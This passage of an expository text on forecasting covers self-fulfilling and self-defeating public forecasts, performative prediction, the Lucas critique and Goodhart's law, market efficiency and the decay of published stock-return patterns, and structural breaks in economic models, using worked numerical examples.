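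The theorem is that a correct public forecast can exist, whether or not the forecaster could find it by publishing, correcting and publishing again. The philosopher Roger Buck read it as describing that process of repeated correction, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood it. In the wheat example repeated correction happens to work, because the forecasts run 100, 70, 85, 77.5 and approach 80. If the farmers react three times as strongly, so that the price is 200 − 1.5 × forecast, the forecasts run 100, 50, 125, 12.5 and move further from 80 each time, even though a forecast of 80 would still have been right at the first attempt.

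The farmers also have no motive to make the forecast fail, unlike Moriarty, who gains if he can prove Holmes's prediction wrong. At 80, they get the price they planned for, so none of them regrets believing the forecast.

### Objections to the argument

The theorem proves that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera notes that a forecaster would need to know exactly how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. Suppose the farmers would otherwise expect last year's price of 100 and move only halfway from there towards the official figure. Publishing 80 now leads them to expect 90, and the price is 75. The correct forecast is now 76, which nobody could know without measuring how much the farmers trust the forecast.

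Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social forecasting already arise in private forecasts, which the forecaster keeps secret. Palacio-Vera's model supports this for hermits. If hermits revise their expectations after each mistake, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even when the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe it. For trackers, the main obstacle is credibility. A forecaster whom everyone believes can make a correct public forecast even when no correct private one is possible, because the announcement determines what people do.

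A correct public forecast is also harder to guarantee for a whole economy than for the price of one crop. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a model in which people trade many goods under uncertainty. In that model, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved, a statistically correct public forecast might not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

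Other critics attacked the mathematics. The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon had treated votes as a continuous quantity, although they come in whole numbers, and had tried to establish a fact about society by mathematics alone. He also thought the proof was unnecessary, because everyone knew that published election forecasts sometimes come true. In a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the cosmologist John Barrow also insisted that Brouwer's theorem can't be applied to discrete choices. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), another attack on Simon's proof, explains that philosophers cared because some of them had used self-defeating predictions to argue that social science differs fundamentally from physics.

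The objection that votes come in whole numbers is correct but makes little difference in a large electorate. If raising the published forecast by one vote never shifts the result by more than one vote, each such increase changes the gap between forecast and result by at most two votes. Some forecast must then be right to within one vote. Reactions to polls may also be weak. In a voting experiment published in 1971, people did not switch to the leader or the underdog because of poll results alone, but only when strong emotional appeals were added.

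When a small change in a forecast can cause a large jump in the outcome, there may be no forecast that would turn out to be right. Suppose a government will impose restrictions only if a health agency forecasts that an epidemic will fill 60% or more of hospital beds. With restrictions, 20% of the beds fill up, and without them, 70% do. Any forecast of 60% or more would then be too high because it would trigger restrictions, and any lower forecast would be too low.

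| Published forecast | Restrictions | Beds filled |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 70% |
| 59% | No | 70% |
| 60% | Yes | 20% |
| 70% | Yes | 20% |

No single figure is correct here, because any forecast below 60% is too low and any forecast of 60% or more is too high. The agency can avoid the problem by publishing a conditional forecast of 70% without restrictions and 20% with them. Both parts stay true whatever the government decides, but the public can't learn from either what will happen.

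### Performative prediction

Computer scientists now study this problem because banks, schools and public agencies use statistical models to make decisions about people, and those decisions affect the data used to fit the next model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, though the applicant may never see the prediction. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) had already argued that reacting to a public forecast is fundamentally different from reacting to someone who acts on a private one. The mathematics of performative prediction covers both kinds of reaction.

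*Performative Prediction* gives an example with a biased coin that works equally well for loans. Suppose that 70% of risky borrowers and 30% of safe ones default when a bank charges everyone the same interest rate. A model fitted to these data predicts 70% and 30%, and the bank sets its interest rates accordingly. For every 10 points by which a prediction differs from 50%, the new interest rates move defaults 2.5 points in the same direction from their original level. The default rates therefore become 75% and 25%, and the model is out of date. After the bank refits it, they become 76.25% and 23.75%. With repeated refitting, they settle at about 76.7% and 23.3%, where the predictions match the defaults they help to cause. The paper calls such a model performatively stable.

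Refitting settles if the reaction is weak enough and the measure of error penalises larger misses steeply enough. When the prediction is a single number and the error is squared, a one-point change in the prediction must change the outcome by less than one point. The first wheat example meets this condition, with a change of half a point, but the second fails it, with a change of one and a half. In the hospital example, the prediction would alternate between 70% and 20% forever. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that if any one of their assumptions is dropped, there are cases in which refitting never settles.

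A stable model may not be the most accurate one. In the loan example, predicting default rates of 90% and 10% gives the smallest squared error. Borrowers then default at rates of 80% and 20%, so each prediction is off by ten points. But because the borrowers have become more predictable, the average squared error falls from 0.179 with the stable model to 0.170. The bank would improve its score by exaggerating, but it would also push more of the risky borrowers into default.

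### Accurate forecasts that are useless

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a calibrated forecast is always achievable for outcomes within a limited range, even when a small change in the forecast can abruptly change how people react and the forecaster doesn't know their reaction in advance. The forecaster makes many forecasts and sees the outcome after each. A computer program tracks the errors of similar past forecasts and chooses the next forecast so that these errors tend to cancel out. Afterward, the forecaster keeps all the forecasting rules the program used and picks one at random for each new case.

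Choosing the forecast at random avoids the problem of thresholds. Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann had reached a similar answer for Holmes in their 1944 book on game theory. With the payoffs they assumed, Holmes should get off early with a probability of 60%, and Moriarty should go on to Dover with the same probability. In the hospital example, the agency could publish a forecast of 60% about 22% of the time and 59% the rest of the time. The average forecast and the average share of beds filled would then both be 59.2%.

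Every individual forecast is wrong. The outcome is 40 points lower than the forecast after an announcement of 60%, and 11 points higher after an announcement of 59%. These errors average out when all forecasts of about 60% are grouped together, but they are obvious when the 59% and 60% forecasts are checked separately. The guarantee of accuracy covers only tests that treat nearly identical forecasts in nearly the same way.

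In an example from Perdomo, an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if it is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but the event happens about half the time either way, so the forecasts explain none of the variation. The average squared error is 0.25, the largest possible in this setting. Forecasting 0% would make the event happen 1% of the time, and forecasting 100% would make it happen 99% of the time. Either would reduce the error to 0.01. If the event were a recession, a forecaster who cared only about the score would have no reason to prefer the forecast that made it unlikely. Perdomo therefore argues that people have to decide what they want predictions to achieve, as well as how accurate they should be.

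The method also needs many forecasts. The simplest test is whether forecasts are right on average. For a lender with a million loans, Perdomo's formula guarantees with 95% confidence that the average error is below one percentage point. For a central bank with 300 quarterly forecasts, it guarantees only that the average error is below about 46 points. These are worst cases, and the real error may be much smaller. But the central bank's forecasts would take 75 years to make, and the public would have to react to them in the same way throughout. The result is useful for lenders and schools, but it does little to answer Morgenstern's doubts about forecasting a national economy.

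### The Lucas critique and Goodhart's law

People react to policies as well as to forecasts, and this can make the models that governments use to choose policies unreliable. The economist Robert Lucas described the problem in 1976. A model fitted to past data reflects how people behaved under past policies. If the government changes its policy, people change their expectations and behavior, so the model may wrongly predict the new policy's effects.

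Suppose that the unemployment rate follows this rule:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

In a simple example, inflation varies around 2% for years and people expect 2%. Unemployment is 6% when inflation is 2% and 5% when it is 4%. To reduce unemployment, the government decides to keep inflation at 4%, and its model forecasts 5% unemployment. Unemployment falls to 5% at first. But once people expect 4% inflation, they allow for it in wages and prices, and unemployment returns to 6% while inflation stays at 4%.

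American experience in the 1970s seemed to support this. Between 1969 and 1975, unemployment rose from 3.5% to 8.5% even though inflation rose from about 5% to about 9%. The critique doesn't explain all of this, since oil prices had jumped in the meantime. Its general importance is also uncertain, because a 1995 review of the published evidence by Neil Ericsson and John Irons found almost no cases in which anyone had shown that a model failed for the reason Lucas gave. Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that policy does not change, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Many central banks later did so, but they still made the errors of 2008.

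Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities try to use it for control. This is Goodhart's law, better known in the form that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the 1970s the British authorities tried to limit the amount of money in the economy by penalising banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. The banks responded by arranging for companies to borrow directly from investors, which the official measure did not include. When the government lifted the penalties in 1980, much of this lending returned to the banks' books, and the measured money supply grew far faster than its target. Inflation still fell from 18% in 1980 to under 5% in 1983.

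A credit score can also become less accurate when people react to it. In a simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, loan applicants learn how the bank's model works and change details such as their number of open credit lines. This lowers their predicted risk but doesn't affect whether they repay. The number of credit lines helps predict repayment only while applicants have no reason to manipulate it, much as a pattern in prices lasts only until traders exploit it.

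### Moore's law as a roadmap

A pattern can continue after people turn it into a target. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year, and he forecast that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years, and the industry roughly kept to that pace for about four decades.

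In the early 1990s the American Semiconductor Industry Association turned the trend into a plan. Each new generation of chips required many companies to have new equipment and materials ready at the same time. A company that made machines for printing finer lines had little reason to invest unless others would supply suitable coatings and testing equipment. The association's roadmap gave all of them target sizes for the features on a chip in each of the next 15 years, and a list of unsolved technical problems. Industry groups from Europe and Asia joined in the late 1990s, and the last edition appeared in 2016.

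The suppliers were trackers in Palacio-Vera's sense, since each wanted to move at the pace it expected from the others. Moore said in 1996 that his law had become more or less self-fulfilling, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't move as fast as it predicted. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This supports Moore's account, since it suggests that progress stayed steady partly because the industry kept spending more on it.

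But the trend began long before the roadmap, so the roadmap can't have caused it. Companies didn't simply follow its dates, either. The 1994 edition gave 2001 as the date for chips with 180-nanometre features, and the 1997 edition changed it to 1999. Companies were probably trying to get ahead of competitors who had read the same document, in which case the roadmap helped make its own dates wrong.

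Shared expectations also did not overcome physical limits. In 2000 Intel expected processors to run at 10 gigahertz by 2011, but heat kept them at around 4. For decades Intel had aimed to introduce a new generation of chips every two years, but in 2015 it admitted that they were arriving about every two and a half.

Nobody knows how fast chips would have improved without Moore's forecast, but the roadmap probably affected the timing of progress more than its direction. For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper, so companies would have wanted to make them anyway. Without a common schedule, though, they would have found it harder to have everything ready at once.

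## Informational efficiency, or why known patterns disappear

In financial markets, people react to a forecast by trading on it. If investors learn that a share costing 100 today will be worth 120 next week, they buy it until it costs about 120 today. The forecast was right, but it no longer helps anyone predict how the price will change. Once a price reflects everything investors know, only news they can't foresee can move it.

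### Samuelson's proof

Since Louis Bachelier's thesis of 1900, a few mathematicians and economists had suspected that price changes are unpredictable. Paul Samuelson's *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted 2015) showed why price changes should be unpredictable if investors use their information well.

Suppose a claim pays 100 if a company wins a lawsuit and nothing if it loses. Investors think the company has a 60% chance of winning, so the claim costs 60, leaving aside interest and any reward for risk. Tomorrow the judge will decide whether to admit a key document, and this will move the chance of winning to either 90% or 30%. If p is the probability of the good news, then

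p × 90 + (1 − p) × 30 = 60

and p must be one half. If investors thought the good news had a probability of 75%, the claim would already cost 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 30 = 75. Everyone knows that the price will move by 30 tomorrow, but nobody who accepts today's price can expect a gain.

Rises and falls don't have to be equally likely. If the news could move the chance of winning only to 90% or 50%, the rise would have a probability of 25%. The price would then probably fall by 10, but the smaller chance of a rise of 30 would make up for it. In general, the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by their probabilities, equals today's price:

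E[price tomorrow | information today] = price today

A quantity with this property is called a martingale.

Samuelson's theorem applies to futures, which are contracts to buy something at a fixed price on a later date. The price of the thing itself can still be predictable. Suppose wheat normally costs 100, and half of any departure from 100 disappears each month on average. If wheat costs 120 today, everyone can expect it to cost about 110 next month and 105 the month after. But the price of a contract for delivery in two months is already 105, and its expected price next month is also 105, so the foreseeable fall in the price of wheat brings the holder no expected gain or loss.

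### The information behind a price

In 1970 the economist Eugene Fama reviewed the evidence for what became known as the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices fully reflect available information. He distinguished three forms. In the weak form, the information consists of past prices, so nobody can profit from studying price charts. The semi-strong form adds everything else that is public, such as company accounts, and the strong form adds private information.

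A price can be a martingale for one person and predictable for another. If the judge's clerk knows that the document will be admitted, the clerk can foresee a rise from 60 to 90 to which everyone else gives a 50% chance. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict*, therefore argues that a claim that a market is efficient is incomplete unless it specifies the information. He cites a model by Albert Kyle in which one trader knows what an asset is worth and others trade for reasons unrelated to its value. A dealer sees only the total of their orders and sets the price at the best estimate of the asset's value given that total, so the dealer can't predict the next price change, but the informed trader can.

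### Revisions of forecasts

The rule for the lawsuit claim also applies to forecasts that nobody trades on. A forecaster who gives a recession a 60% chance but expects to raise this to 70% next month should say 70% now. If the forecaster uses all the available information, nobody can foresee which way the next revision will go.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested this by checking whether earlier revisions to a forecast of the same event, such as growth in a particular year, helped predict later ones. He ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of them, revisions tended to be followed by further revisions in the same direction. The forecasts probably covered overlapping years, so this is weaker evidence than 51 independent tests would be, but chance is an unlikely explanation.

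Suppose a forecaster cuts a growth forecast by 0.4 points, and each cut is typically followed by another half as large. The later cuts will be about 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on, for a total of 0.8 points. A reader who knows this pattern can subtract the whole 0.8 from the original forecast at once and get a better forecast from the same information. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, examined about 1,200 revisions by four major forecasters and the consensus between 1978 and 1982. The forecasters absorbed news slowly, as if they were reluctant to make large, sudden changes.

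The test is less conclusive for a consensus forecast. If half the forecasters hear some news this month and the other half next month, each may revise efficiently while their average moves in two steps. Forecasts can also fail the test when their revisions tend to reverse one another, as *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) discusses.

A forecast can pass the test and still be inaccurate. In *News or Noise?*, Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) studied revisions to the first official estimates of American output. The revisions were large, but nobody could have predicted them from what was known when the first estimates came out. The statisticians had used their information well, but they had too little of it to make accurate estimates.

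### What remains predictable in an efficient market

Efficiency rules out much less forecasting than people often suppose. Noguer i Alonso notes that a martingale restricts only the average of the next price change. Suppose a share moves up or down by 1% on calm days and by 3% on turbulent days, which tend to cluster. The share may be equally likely to rise or fall each day, yet investors can forecast the size of tomorrow's move. Real markets behave like this, and banks routinely forecast volatility.

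An efficient market can also have some predictable returns. If the company in the lawsuit is likely to win only when the economy is booming, the claim pays when investors need money least. They may then offer only 55 for it, although they think it has a 60% chance of paying 100. Buyers can expect a return of 9%, which compensates them for risk. Anyone who reads the price as a probability gets 55% instead of 60%. Traders use such risk-adjusted probabilities to price other claims, but they don't treat them as the real odds. Sims (1980), in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices*, likewise stresses that prices in a competitive market need not be martingales.

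Rewards for risk are hard to measure, even when they are large. Noguer i Alonso uses rough figures for shares, an average return of 5% a year above safe investments and a volatility of 15%. Dividing one by the other gives 0.33. For a conventional test to have an 80% chance of detecting this reward at the 5% significance level, the data must cover about

((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.33)² ≈ 70 years

Recording prices every minute instead of every month doesn't shorten the time needed to estimate an average return, because the estimate depends only on the first and last prices. A return can therefore be predictable in principle even when no one has enough data to show it.

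A pattern can be real but unprofitable, because investors pay for each trade and for borrowed money, and large purchases push up the price. Suppose a share will rise by 1%, but each million dollars an investor puts into it raises the average purchase price by 0.05%. The largest possible profit is then $50,000, from investing $10 million, and investing $20 million yields no profit. A fund with billions to invest would therefore gain little from the forecast, even though it is correct.

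Market efficiency doesn't limit how well people can forecast output or technology. Air conditioner sales predictably rise in summer, but investors already allow for this, so the manufacturer's share price doesn't jump every June. Steady improvement in computer chips can likewise be predictable and already reflected in share prices. Efficiency can therefore explain a failure to predict share prices in 2008, but not a failure to predict unemployment.

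House prices are a less clear case. In 1989 Karl Case and Robert Shiller found that when prices in an American city rose in one year, they tended to keep rising the next year. Houses are slow and expensive to trade and hard to bet against, so someone who could show in 2006 that prices would fall by a fifth might not have moved them much. Efficiency therefore explains less of the failure to forecast that fall than it first appears to.

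### Exchange rates

Exchange rates are a good test because currencies are cheap to trade and economists have detailed theories about them. In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff compared the leading models with the naive forecast that the rate would not change. They used monthly data from March 1973 to June 1981 on the dollar's value against the mark, the yen, the pound and a weighted average of currencies. They fitted each model to the data available at the time, forecast 1, 6 and 12 months ahead, then added the next month's data and repeated the exercise.

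They also gave the economic models information that no real forecaster has, the actual later values of the interest rates, money and output that the models use to explain exchange rates. Even so, none of the models reliably beat the naive forecast. Relationships that seemed to explain past exchange rates were little help in predicting new ones.

Later researchers found exceptions, but few of them held up in other periods. In 1995 Nelson Mark reported that a model of money and output could beat the naive forecast over three to four years. Others showed that his result depended on the sample and on which version of the revised data was used. Yin-Wong Cheung, Menzie Chinn and Antonio Garcia Pascual tried a wider set of models in 2005 and found none that did consistently better than the naive forecast. In a 2013 survey, Barbara Rossi concluded that some models have predictive power for some currencies,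 horizons and periods.

Professional forecasters have not done much better. *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004) found that most economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel could not beat a random walk, which amounts to a forecast of no change.

These failures don't prove that the economic models are wrong. In 2005 Charles Engel and Kenneth West showed that an exchange rate will behave almost like a random walk, even when the model is correct, if it depends mainly on conditions far in the future and changes in those conditions tend to last. Investors react immediately to news about the future, which leaves little predictable movement.

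The success of the naive forecast does not prove that the currency market is efficient. If Australian deposits pay 5% and Japanese deposits pay 2%, the Australian dollar should lose about 3% a year against the yen, apart from any reward for risk. Otherwise investors could borrow yen, lend Australian dollars and expect to profit. On average, high-interest currencies have lost less than the gap in interest rates, and the strategy has been profitable over long periods, with heavy losses in crises such as 2008. Economists still disagree about how much of the profit is a reward for that risk and how much comes from mispricing.

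### What happened to published patterns

Academic journals describe many patterns that seem to predict which shares will do better than others. If prices reflect public information, investors should trade on a genuine pattern once they read about it, and their trading should weaken it.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tested this on 97 patterns from 80 studies. For each pattern, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. They then compared the returns across three periods.

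| Period | Average return per month | Estimated fall from first period |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered by the original study | 0.58% | – |
| After those years, before publication | 0.40% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.26% | 58% |

The estimated falls differ slightly from those implied by the averages because McLean and Pontiff allowed for differences between the patterns. Researchers who search through enough data will find patterns that arose by luck, and these should disappear as soon as the original sample ends. Luck can therefore explain a fall of at most 26%, and they estimate that publication accounts for the remaining 32 percentage points.

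Other details support the idea that investors read the studies and traded on them. After publication, short selling increased in the shares with low predicted returns, and trading volume rose. Returns remained higher for patterns involving shares that are risky or expensive to trade. The adjustment was slow, since most of the further decline came in the third and fourth years after publication. General changes over time, such as cheaper trading, do not seem to explain the fall in returns, which was still 53% after McLean and Pontiff removed effects common to all the patterns in the same month.

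Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, make this interpretation less certain. They had a computer build 29,000 ratios from company accounts, with no theory behind them, and kept those that predicted returns about as well as published patterns in the same years. In later years, the published patterns kept 53% of their original return and the computer-generated ones 51%. If publication were the main reason for the decline, the unpublished ratios should have kept more of their return.

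The comparison can't isolate the effect of publication, because the computer found many of the same themes as the journals, such as the poor returns of companies that invest heavily or issue new shares. Someone trading on a published pattern would also weaken similar unpublished ones. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues looked at the 20 kinds of ratio that had worked best between 1963 and 1980. Their returns didn't decline on average from 1981 to 2004, but then fell to about 40% of the original level. Luck in the original sample can't explain such a late decline. Academic research and cheaper data and trading probably all contributed, but the exact share of each is unknown.

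The decline also casts doubt on some explanations of why the patterns existed. If a return compensates investors for risk, they have no reason to change their behaviour after reading about it. Yet patterns that the original studies attributed to risk faded too, and if anything did slightly worse than comparable patterns generated by computer.

CFM's *Academic Papers* reports the investment firm's finding that year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation in how much the patterns' risk-adjusted performance fell, with recent patterns losing more than old ones. This could mean that investors now react faster, or that researchers have had to search harder and so report more flukes. Patterns that took more steps to calculate also declined more, which suggests flukes.

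One trading firm's records are harder to explain by luck. In 1991 J. Doyne Farmer, whose roulette computer was described earlier, helped found Prediction Company, which traded shares automatically. Farmer (2008), in *Physics v. Mathematics*, described how well one of the firm's signals would have predicted price movements two weeks ahead. The signal's correlation with those movements fell from 12 or 13% in 1975 to between 3 and 5% in 1998. The firm had built its model on data from about 1990 onwards, so any overfitting should have made the signal look best in the later years, but it was strongest in the earlier years, which the firm hadn't used.

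Even at its best, the signal explained less than 2% of the variation in prices (0.13 squared). A signal that weak can be profitable for someone who makes thousands of trades, but most of it took 23 years to disappear. Farmer guesses that the number of firms using such methods grew from about ten to a thousand between 1991 and 2008.

### Who pays for the research

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that prices cannot be perfectly efficient if information is costly. In the lawsuit example, suppose an investor can pay a legal expert $1,000 to find out how the judge will rule. If the price jumps to 90 or drops to 30 as soon as the investor starts trading, the investor earns nothing and loses the fee. Nobody will then pay for the research, so the price will stay at 60 until the ruling. But then anyone who does pay can earn $30 on every claim.

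Research can be profitable if prices adjust slowly enough. If the investor can trade 50 claims before the price moves, the profit is $1,500 minus the $1,000 research fee, or $500. This profit attracts competitors, which leaves fewer claims for each investor. Once each can trade only about 33, the profit just covers the fee and no more competitors join. Prices are then efficient for everyone except the people who pay to be better informed, and those people earn no more than their costs. According to the Thinking Ahead Institute, Farmer made the same point when he argued that markets that are efficient at first order must be inefficient at second order.

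Nobody has a good measure of how inefficient markets still are. Farmer recalled a conference in 2000 at which well-known investors put markets at about 98% efficient, but none could explain what the number meant. His own guess was 20 or 30%, and he admitted that he couldn't justify it either.

Informed investors may also be unable to correct a price they know to be wrong. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that investors who bet against mistaken prices usually do so with other people's money. An investor who sells a share short at 80 because it is worth 60 will profit if the price falls. But if the price first rises to 110, the investor has lost 30 a share on paper, and lenders or clients may demand their money back before the price comes down.

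Market prices can be obviously wrong. In March 2000, the technology company 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm to the public and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders, about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at about $95, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $143. It closed at about $82. Investors could have profited by buying 3Com and selling Palm short, but few were willing to lend them Palm shares, and the gap took months to close.

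Andrew Lo's adaptive markets hypothesis of 2004 holds that market efficiency changes over time. In his account, trading strategies compete much as species do. A profitable pattern attracts traders until it can no longer support them all. Some then give up or go bankrupt, after which the pattern may return. This fits the slow decline of Prediction Company's signal better than does a theory in which prices adjust at once. But the hypothesis is hard to refute, because it allows predictability to rise or fall at almost any time unless someone specifies in advance which conditions matter.

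Samuelson backed a firm that moved away from his theory. According to *When Theory Collided With Financial Markets*, a group of economists founded the firm, Commodities Corporation, in 1970 to profit from superior research into supply and demand. After a series of trades nearly bankrupted it in 1971, it switched to trend following, buying what had been rising and selling what had been falling. Even in a weakly efficient market, past prices should not help traders profit this way. The firm's success is little evidence that trend following works, because we don't hear about the trend followers who were less lucky.

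### Unpredictable prices can still be wrong

Efficiency implies that price changes are hard to predict, but prices can be hard to predict for other reasons. In his column *The butterfly effect and efficient market hypothesis*, the applied mathematician David Orrell (2014) argues that the theory is right for the wrong reasons, because real investors influence one another and often act on emotion. He attributes the unpredictability of prices to an economy too complex to model.

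Farmer's lecture gives some evidence that prices move for reasons other than news. He cites a study of how the *New York Times* explained the 100 largest daily moves in American share prices over 40 years. In most cases the newspaper had no real news to report, and it sometimes described only the mood of investors. He also cites work by John Campbell and Robert Shiller in which share prices differed from an estimate of their underlying value by a factor of two for decades at a time. That estimate relies on past dividends, so defenders of efficiency can reply that investors had good reason to expect future dividends to be different.

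The reply is hard to refute because every test of efficiency also depends on a theory of what return investors should earn. In American data, shares have done unusually well after periods of low prices. This may mean that prices were too low or that investors demanded a larger reward for risk at the time.

Large pricing errors can also be hard to detect from price changes. If the stock market is 30% too high and loses the excess over ten years, returns are lower by about 3 percentage points a year. With a volatility of 15%, the formula given earlier implies that detecting such a steady effect would take almost 200 years of data. Investors may therefore be unable to predict price changes even when prices are badly wrong, and a lack of predictable patterns is weak evidence that a high price is justified.

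### Whether the argument extends to research and business

People often apply the same reasoning outside financial markets. If a new product or line of research were obviously promising, someone should already have tried it, so either someone tried it and failed or it is less promising than it looks. This reasoning is partly right, because easy opportunities do not last long where many capable people are looking for the same thing and can profit from finding it.

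But research and business often lack the conditions that make prices efficient. One investor with enough money can correct a share price in minutes, and everyone else can see the new price. A company that tries an idea usually does so in secret, and may never tell anyone if the idea fails. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish an idea that ten companies have abandoned from one that no company has tried.

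Feedback on new technologies is also slow. A new drug or a new kind of factory may take ten years to succeed or fail, and each attempt differs from the last, so mistaken beliefs can survive for a long time. Prediction Company, by contrast, could learn within two weeks whether a forecast was right and collect thousands of examples in a year.

Sceptics of a popular research field have no equivalent of short selling, either. They can decline to work in the field but can't profit from its failure, so the most optimistic people decide how much money it gets. The case of Palm suggests that overvaluation can persist when betting against something is difficult. Neglect of a good idea is easier to correct in principle, because one believer can start a company, but that believer still needs money, skilled people and often a regulator's permission.

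The reward for finding a good idea may also be small. In 2004 Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations had created since 1948, with most of the rest going to consumers. An inventor may therefore have little reason to pursue an idea that would benefit everyone else enormously, whereas an investor who spots an underpriced share keeps most of the gain from buying it.

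Even in the stock market, some opportunities lasted for decades. The patterns that Chen and colleagues' computer found in accounts from before 1980 kept working until about 2004, though the accounts were public and the patterns were profitable. Searching 29,000 ratios would have been expensive in 1980, which may explain part of the delay. If investors took more than twenty years to use up such patterns, the lack of success so far with an idea in research or business is fairly weak evidence that it wouldn't work.

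## Changes in the underlying process and discoveries nobody can foresee

Statistical forecasting relies on the future resembling the past in some respect. If the process behind the data changes permanently, which economists call a structural break, a method fitted to older data can keep failing long afterward. David Hendry, Michael Clements and Grayham Mizon argue that shifts in averages cause most of the systematic failures in economic forecasting, in which successive errors have the same sign. Such shifts can result from discoveries and inventions, which some philosophers have argued are impossible to predict.

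### When an average shifts

Suppose that economic growth follows this rule:

y(t) = m + 0.5 × (y(t−1) − m) + noise

Here y(t) is growth in year t, and m is its long-run average. Half of any departure from the average disappears each year, and the noise averages zero. For decades m has been 3%, and a forecaster has learned the rule exactly. Then m falls to 0% without the forecaster noticing. The table shows what happens if we leave out the noise.

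| Year after the shift | Actual growth | Old model's forecast | "No change" forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 1.88 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 1.69 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 0.01 |

The old model's forecast is 1.5 percentage points too high every year, because it always predicts that growth will move halfway back to 3%. The "no change" forecast is just as wrong in the first year, but its error then halves each year.

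The old model still contains the right cause, last year's growth, with the right coefficient. Only its average is out of date, yet it now forecasts less accurately than the naive rule, which contains no causes. If the noise has a variance of 1, the correct model's average squared error before the shift is 1, while the naive forecast's is 1.33 because it leaves out the pull towards the average. After the shift, the old model's error rises to 3.25, and the naive forecast's soon returns to 1.33. On these numbers, the naive forecast does better overall if the model is out of date for more than roughly one year in seven.

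Other mistakes do less harm. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, show that a model without some of the relevant causes forecasts less accurately, but its errors still average zero as long as the averages don't change. The same is true if a coefficient changes. Someone who keeps using 0.5 in the example after the true figure has dropped to 0.2 will forecast too much growth after good years and too little after bad ones, but the mistake makes no difference when growth is at its average. In an interview with Ericsson, *Economic Forecasting in Theory and Practice* (2016), Hendry recalled that he noticed this while giving a seminar and told the audience he was astonished.

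The British Treasury ran into this problem in the late 1980s, with a type of model that Hendry had helped to develop. A 1986 law made it easier to borrow, and for about three years consumers spent more than they earned. Because spending was high relative to income by past standards, the models forecast that it would fall back, but it kept rising. Hendry told Ericsson that he was partly to blame for the poor forecasts. Easier credit was enough to make the forecasts fail, even if people had not formed new expectations about policy, the cause that Lucas stressed.

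The same thing happened in the Great Recession. *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics* (Hendry, 2017) shows forecasts for those years from COMPASS, a later Bank of England model. They wrongly showed growth recovering while output was still falling sharply. Forecasts from a much simpler model of American output, which used only past output, were wrong in the same way.

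### Repairs and what they cost

Hendry (2005) acknowledges in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* that naive methods have often beaten large econometric models. Spyros Makridakis, who organised a series of forecasting competitions, concluded with a colleague that simplicity was the key to a good forecast. But Hendry and Clements think the winning methods did well because they adapt quickly. Using the average of all past values as a forecast is as simple as using the latest value, but after 30 years of 3% growth and 10 years of none, the average still gives a forecast of 2.25%, while the latest value gives zero.

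*SynForecast* (2026) compared forecasts for pairs of simulated monthly series that were identical except that one had a sudden, lasting jump at a chosen date. A naive method that repeats the value from the same month a year earlier became less accurate only if the jump fell within the last year of data. A neural network that uses the last 18 months did badly when the jump fell inside that window, but was almost unaffected by older jumps. A standard statistical method fitted to the whole history became slightly less accurate with any jump six or more months before the end of the data.

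Forecasters can correct a model without knowing what has changed, usually by intercept correction, which adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. In the growth example, the old model is 1.5 points too high in the first year, and subtracting 1.5 from later forecasts makes them right again, apart from noise. But each corrected forecast contains last year's noise as well as this year's, which doubles the average squared error from 1 to 2. That is still better than the uncorrected error of 3.25 after the shift, but it makes forecasts worse in years when nothing has shifted. Using the average of the last four errors reduces the average squared error to 1.25, but the correction then takes four years to work fully. In 1985 Hendry asked economists at the Federal Reserve why they adjusted their forecasts this way if their model was any good. About ten years later, he and Clements worked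 out why it helps.

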